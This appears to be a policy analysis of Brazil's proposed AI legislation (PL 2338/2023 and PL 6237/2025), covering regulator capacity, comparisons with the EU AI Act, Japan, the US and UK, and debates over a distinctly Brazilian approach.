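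The government responded to the problem of initiative on 8 December 2025 with a new bill, PL 6237/2025. In a technical note, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br, 2026) describes it as a complement to PL 2338/2023, meant to avoid that problem. But the government also changed the design, so Marques Junior (2025), in *Indicação nº 121/2025*, asked the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers to study the new bill and attached its text.

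Under PL 6237/2025, the highest body would be a Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence (CBIA), made up of the heads of up to five ministries and the head of the ANPD. The council would approve strategic guidelines for the ANPD and the sector regulators. The ANPD would still issue general rules and supervise activities without a regulator. Within their fields, the sector regulators could add uses to the high-risk list after an impact analysis and public participation, and could relax or waive some duties. When investigating anti-competitive conduct, Cade could order developers of high-risk systems to give it access to their training data.

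As CGI.br points out, the Senate's text makes the ANPD the competent authority. On the new council, the CBIA, ministers could outnumber the ANPD five to one. The EU AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers independently and impartially. The CBIA would set policy and not decide individual cases, but its ministers could influence the rules for AI systems that their ministries use.

PL 6237/2025 also depends on the main bill, which contains most of the duties and rights the new system would enforce. Barbieri Advogados says Congress must combine the two before or during the Chamber's vote.

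### Whether the authorities have the capacity

Solving the constitutional problem would not give the regulators more staff or money. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence*, Serra (2025) used 52 documents to compare AI regulation in eight jurisdictions and concluded that Brazil was trying to replicate EU rules without the capacity to enforce them. Serra describes the ANPD as having limited autonomy, little funding and few technical staff, and warns that countries may copy a respected model to gain legitimacy and then fail to apply it.

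This description of the ANPD relies on publications from 2023 and 2024, so it is partly out of date. In September 2025 the government converted the authority into a regulatory agency, which should give it more autonomy. Its workload grew at the same time, because it had to enforce the new child-protection law.

Serra also suggests that compliance costs may discourage investment, citing AI investment of $8 billion in the EU and $67.9 billion in the United States. These figures are weak evidence because the European one is for 2024 and the American one for 2023, and the EU's high-risk rules had not begun to apply in either year.

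The LGPD gives a better idea of how long enforcement can take. Congress passed it in 2018, the ANPD began work in 2020, and the first significant penalty came in 2023, according to Barbieri Advogados. The firm estimated in March 2026 that an AI law following the same path might not have meaningful enforcement until 2030 or later, even if Congress passed it that year. The comparison may be too pessimistic, since the ANPD started from nothing in 2020 and now has experience with companies such as Meta. But assessing an AI system can require technical skills that data protection cases often do not.

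### Copying and adaptation

One reply to these criticisms is that Brazil is adapting the European model rather than copying it. Data Privacy Brasil (2025) analysed the public hearings that the Chamber's special committee held between May and September 2025 and found that they pointed towards a Brazilian approach, distinct from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. However, hearings show what participants wanted, and the Chamber has not yet produced a text that would write this approach into law.

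The Senate's text is firmer evidence that Brazil has adapted the European model. Barbieri Advogados argues that Brazil deliberately changed the model by adding the chapter of rights. The SIA also builds on existing Brazilian regulators. Even ITS Rio, which criticises the Brazilian debate for trying to reproduce the European model, says the bill is in some respects more demanding than the EU AI Act.

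Adaptation can make enforcement harder, though. Each right in the bill gives people new grounds for complaints, which the ANPD, the sector regulators or the courts will have to handle. Barbieri Advogados calls the chapter of rights a theoretical innovation, but considers the bill's central weakness to be the gap between its ambitions and the authorities' capacity.

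## The case for a Brazilian approach

### Souza's call for a national vision

Besides asking for changes to the bill, Souza told the Senate at the end of his October 2023 speech that Brazil needed its own vision of AI, one that made use of the country's identity. According to the Senado Federal transcript, he wanted the branches of government to coordinate work that each was doing separately. Congress was debating the bill, the executive had published a national AI strategy, and the ANPD was consulting the public on a regulatory sandbox. Luís Roberto Barroso, then president of the Supreme Court, had recently called for tools to make judges more efficient.

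Souza was also thinking of international negotiations, because Brazil was about to host the G20. He urged the senators to look carefully at the "Brazilian DNA", by which he meant sustainability, diversity and the country's experience of multistakeholder dialogue, in which companies, researchers and civil society help the government shape the rules for new technologies.

Souza was speaking for Abranet, and he told the senators that the call for coordination came from the association's recent positions. But he had made related points in his own name. In *Inteligência Artificial & Regulação*, a set of slides he prepared as a UERJ professor, Souza (2018) argued that the debate had to involve several sectors and take account of other jurisdictions and national strategies. He added that Brazilian law already contained important elements on liability and data protection.

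Souza did not explain to the senators what sustainability and diversity would mean for the law, but Cynthia Picolo of Lapin had given examples earlier in the hearing. She wanted companies to disclose their energy consumption, and a regulator with the power to limit their use of natural resources. She cited a data centre under construction in Uruguay that would use up to 7.6 million litres of water on a summer day, as much as 55,000 people use at home. She also wanted AI to preserve Brazil's roughly 274 Indigenous languages, and warned of cultural erasure if it did not.

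In his chapter on Brazil, Souza (2025) similarly argues that because most foundation models are trained mainly on English, they can marginalise Portuguese speakers, and speakers of regional dialects and Indigenous languages even more. The bill does not require linguistic diversity, but it calls for innovation that reflects local and regional realities. Souza sees this as an opening for public funding of Portuguese-language and Brazil-centred models.

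Many Brazilian scholars argue for a national approach by referring to the Global South, the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia. Souza did not use the term in his speech, and in the chapter he compares Brazil with the rest of Latin America.

### The Marco Civil as a method of lawmaking

The main precedent for multistakeholder dialogue is the Marco Civil. It began in response to a cybercrime bill that critics thought would criminalise ordinary internet use. In 2009 the Ministry of Justice and the law school of the Getulio Vargas Foundation in Rio opened an online consultation. In the first phase, people commented on general themes such as privacy and liability, and the organisers used the comments to write a draft. In the second phase, in 2010, anyone could comment on each article of the draft and read others' comments.

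The first draft of the law would have made platforms liable if they ignored a private notice to remove content. After commenters objected that this would encourage censorship, the drafters required a court order instead, and the rule became Article 19. The government sent the bill to Congress in 2011, and Congress passed it in 2014.

Drawing on this, Souza recommended a "principles-based approach to avoid imminent obsolescence" in an article with Ronaldo Lemos and Fabro Steibel, quoted in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in Brazil* (Figueira, Garrote and Zanatta, 2024). Souza and his co-authors also wrote that some regulation was necessary to protect fundamental rights. His recommendation does not mean he supports principles alone, and the Marco Civil itself has specific rules on liability and data retention.

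ITS Rio wanted a similar process for AI. In May 2024 it sent comments on a new draft of the bill to the rapporteur, Senator Eduardo Gomes. ITS Rio's *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023* (2024) criticized the Senate for relying on hearings and written submissions, with little diversity among the participants. It also said that the Senate, unlike Brazil's central bank in its consultations, had not formally explained which suggestions it had accepted or rejected. It asked for a calendar of further consultations using several methods, including online civic tools, and cited the Marco Civil and the LGPD as examples.

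The 2023 hearing shows the difference. Members of the public could send in questions, and the chair read out 13 of them at the end. Each speaker then had about two minutes and could choose which to answer; Souza chose one about copyright. Nobody outside the room could comment on an article of the bill and see whether the text changed.

The bill still had more public input than its predecessors. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice reports that critics faulted PL 21/2020 and the national AI strategy for giving little weight to public participation, and that the commission of jurists took precautions to do better. According to Figueira and colleagues, none of the commission's 18 members was Black or Indigenous, though its hearings were more diverse.

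Wide consultation does not guarantee a lasting result either. The online comments helped shape Article 19, which the Supreme Court held partly unconstitutional in 2025.

### ITS Rio's three models

ITS Rio also wanted legislators to look at other countries. In July 2024 it published *Como regular a Inteligência Artificial?* ("How to regulate artificial intelligence?"), which sets out three models of regulation. The text seems to date from early 2024, since it describes the EU AI Act as still in the final stage of negotiation. It lists no authors or funder. The file name on ITS Rio's website includes "Microsoft", but the text does not mention the company, so any role it had is unknown.

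| Model | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Authorities apply existing laws to AI | Avoids duplicate rules and unnecessary costs | Rules can become inconsistent between sectors, or outdated |
| Emergent | Legislators write new law specifically for AI | Deals directly with current technology | Can duplicate existing rules and overlook differences between sectors |
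| Ethical or principles-based | General principles guide development and use | Flexible, so it stays current for longer | People disagree about values, and enforcement is weak |

ITS Rio puts the EU AI Act and PL 2338/2023 in the emergent group. It says countries can combine the models, as its own examples do. The Brazilian bill also combines them, because it leaves consumer claims to existing law and begins with a list of principles.

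ITS Rio used Japan as its example of incorporation. In 2023 the chair of the government's AI council, Yutaka Matsuo, called the European rules too restrictive. The council wanted to apply existing law first and add flexible rules for particular sectors only where that law fell short. Japan had already changed its traffic law to allow driverless vehicles under certain conditions. It has since moved towards writing new law. Its general AI law, passed in May 2025, set up a headquarters led by the prime minister and requires a national AI plan, but it has no fines and nothing like the European duties.

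The United States combined incorporation with principles. ITS Rio described President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of the most advanced systems to share safety test results with the government. It also described the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which it dated to the same month, though the document was published a year earlier. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, on his first day back in office. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress had passed no general AI law by then.

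In a 2023 policy, the United Kingdom asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness. The minister responsible, Michelle Donelan, said the government did not intend to legislate at first because rushing could burden companies. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised binding rules for developers of the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

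American rules that depend on an executive order can disappear with a change of president, a weakness that ITS Rio's table omits. Brazil's legislative route has been much slower, but a law would be harder to undo.

Souza, who had just returned from a United Nations internet forum in Kyoto, also compared Brazil with Japan at the Senate hearing. He told the senators that a Japanese minister had divided generative AI into two phases. In the first, developers could train a model on protected works under an exception to copyright. In the second, the model's output could raise separate copyright issues. Souza asked Brazil to discuss copyright in more depth and join the global debate, rather than copy Japan's approach.

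ITS Rio concludes that nobody should treat one model as the standard until countries have tested different solutions in different settings. Crum (2025) gives a theoretical reason for this caution in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, drawing on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance. In this theory, independent governments face the same problem without knowing which rules will work, so they try different approaches, watch one another's results and copy selectively. Their rules may converge over time, or remain different if their circumstances differ.

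Crum thinks this describes the EU AI Act's influence better than the Brussels effect does. The risks of AI are more uncertain than those of earlier digital technologies, and much of the Act sets out procedures whose content is still undecided. He treats the two theories as points on a spectrum, and he was predicting the Act's influence rather than measuring it. On his view, Brazil could borrow the Act's risk levels and reject other parts. But Brazil would need results to learn from the EU's experiment, and the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until December 2027.

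### The federal AI plan and the bill

The coordination Souza asked for in 2023 was still missing two years later, according to ITS Rio's *Análise da relação entre o Plano Brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial* (2025). The study compares the bill with the PBIA, the federal government's AI plan, and concludes that Congress and the executive are pursuing opposing aims. It has no named authors, and Souza's chapter does not use it.

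The PBIA lists 37 actions meant to have an immediate impact. ITS Rio classed 20 of them as probably high-risk under the bill and 33 as public-sector projects. Health and education are the most affected, with 10 of the 13 health projects and four of the eight education projects in the high-risk group. Eleven of the 37 use generative AI.

The study then counted the duties the bill would impose on each project. One project, the *prontuário falado*, or spoken medical record, has a budget of about R$2.5 million and would use generative AI to transcribe remote consultations in SUS, Brazil's public health system. ITS Rio counts 68 duties for it: 14 for any use of AI, 14 for the public sector, 31 for high-risk systems and nine for generative AI.

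This is the maximum for developers, deployers and distributors combined. The study did not divide the duties among them, so the Ministry of Health would not necessarily have them all. If the ministry bought the system from the company that built it, the company would have the nine generative AI duties, which apply only to developers. Other duties would fall on both. The LGPD already requires the ministry to meet some of the general duties, such as protecting privacy.

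ITS Rio acknowledges in a footnote to the study that the risk classes are guesses. The bill requires a preliminary assessment to determine a system's level of risk, and nobody can carry one out under the law until it is in force. ITS Rio thought the medical record could count as a tool that assists diagnosis, which is high-risk if it poses a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity. This is plausible because a transcription error could lead to the wrong dose. But if the regulator decided that a doctor's review made the risk small, the maximum would fall from 68 to 37.

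Some of the other classifications are debatable. ITS Rio puts quality control of food purchases for school meals in the high-risk group, but leaves out a project called "Retina sem AnomalIAs", which, judging by its name, would look for abnormalities in the retina.

ITS Rio calls the duties "regulatory brakes" and criticises the PBIA for leaving the cost of compliance out of its budget, but does not estimate that cost. It also warns that heavier rules for the public sector could widen inequality in access to technology, because private clinics could adopt similar tools more easily. This is a reasonable concern, but people who depend on SUS often cannot go elsewhere if a system treats them badly, which is an argument for stricter rules. The study shows that the government needs to plan for compliance, but not that the bill would stop the projects.

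### A defence of the bill as a Brazilian model

Others think the bill already provides the national approach. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, a July article for *Folha de São Paulo*, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) reject both the European model and what they call the Texan strategy of deregulation to attract technology companies. They are not neutral, because Laura Schertel Mendes was rapporteur of the commission of jurists and Bruno Bioni contributed to its text. Bioni's role is reported in *The artificial intelligence legislation in Brazil*, published by Data Privacy Brasil, which he co-directs.

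They point out that the Senate went through four substitute texts before the vote, and argue that the result is not a copy of the EU AI Act. In their view, the European law is prescriptive and likely to become obsolete, while Brazil's bill relies on existing sector regulators and adjusts duties to the context. A system that controls irrigation would not need an algorithmic impact assessment, but one that decides who gets social assistance would have to meet stricter requirements.

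Their irrigation example is compatible with ITS Rio's study, which gives a government service supplying climate data to farmers up to 37 duties. That service would escape the 31 high-risk duties, but ITS Rio also counts duties that apply to any use of AI, to the public sector and to generative AI. The burden does rise with risk, as Bioni and colleagues argue, though even the lowest-risk uses have some duties.

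They contrast Brazil with Europe too sharply in places. They say that Brazil regulates after the fact, but the bill requires assessments of high-risk systems before use, and Souza describes its model as precautionary. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence*, an article published while the bill was in the Senate, found that it mirrored the EU AI Act in many respects. Later drafts changed a good deal but kept the risk-based structure.

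Bioni and colleagues argue that regulation can help innovation, and cite Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank developed with financial institutions. The comparison is better evidence for cooperation between regulators and companies than for this bill, because the central bank built and runs Pix itself. Bioni and colleagues also want the Chamber to improve the text, for example by strengthening Cade's role, creating shared data spaces for training AI and funding digital literacy.

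Bioni and colleagues disagree with Souza about the Goiás law, which they see as deregulation. Souza suggests that states could act as "experimental laboratories", and thinks the law could push the national debate towards transparency and local innovation if it survives legal challenges. Bioni and colleagues object that it emphasises the rights of developers and operators over those of the people affected, and leaves enforcement to a body under the state government, which could be open to political interference. They also say that it seeks to attract data centres without clearly reserving computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities, whereas Souza points to its state computing infrastructure. A law can include both, so they disagree largely about which parts matter more.

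### Racial inequality and dependence on foreign technology

Figueira and colleagues base a different argument on Brazil's history. They want the principles of AI law to draw on Black and Indigenous Brazilian thinkers, such as the feminist scholar Lélia Gonzalez and the Indigenous leader Ailton Krenak, and to differ from those of international bodies such as the OECD. They adopt the researcher Tarcízio Silva's idea of a "double opacity", in which people deny both that racism exists and that technology is political. If legislators accept the myth that Brazil is a racial democracy, they will see a system's bias as a technical fault and miss the discrimination in its data and use.

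They mainly criticize PL 21/2020, which left much to self-regulation. They want binding duties and impact assessments, and PL 2338/2023 has both. It also makes unlawful discrimination one of the criteria for classifying a system as high-risk. Their criticism still applies to how authorities would carry out those assessments and who takes part.

Facial recognition is the usual example. *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* reports that 90% of the people arrested through the technology in Brazil in 2019 were Black. Black and mixed-race Brazilians, who are usually counted together in such statistics, make up a little over half of the population. The 90% figure also depends on where the police put cameras and whom they were already looking for, so it does not measure how often the software was wrong. This influence of local policing supports the case for local rules, because a system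 that passed an accuracy test in Europe could still do unequal harm in Brazil.

Other scholars are more concerned with economic dependence. In *Antropologia da regulação algorítmica*, Kalil (2026) argues that countries of the Global South should judge imported regulatory models in light of their own institutional, political and economic disadvantages. She distinguishes three overlapping ways the Brazilian debate treats AI: as innovation, as a public problem and as infrastructure. Data Privacy Brasil (2024) likewise warns against uncritical legal transplants and even "colonization" by foreign debates.

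In *Alagados*, Noronha makes the broader economic argument without discussing the bill. He thinks access to AI does not guarantee sovereignty, and that Brazil could become an "algorithmic colony" that supplies raw resources to foreign companies. Data Privacy Brasil's *AI Summit* quotes President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva making a similar argument, that control of algorithms and digital infrastructure by a few is "not innovation but domination".

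A law modelled on the EU AI Act can do little about this kind of dependence, because requiring a foreign company to document its model does not provide Brazilian universities with chips or produce a model trained in Portuguese. Archegas and Fernandes (2025), in *Democracia movida a dados*, propose open innovation and a greater diversity of technologies to spread technical power more widely. Such measures need public money and computing capacity, which would have to come mainly from programmes such as the PBIA.
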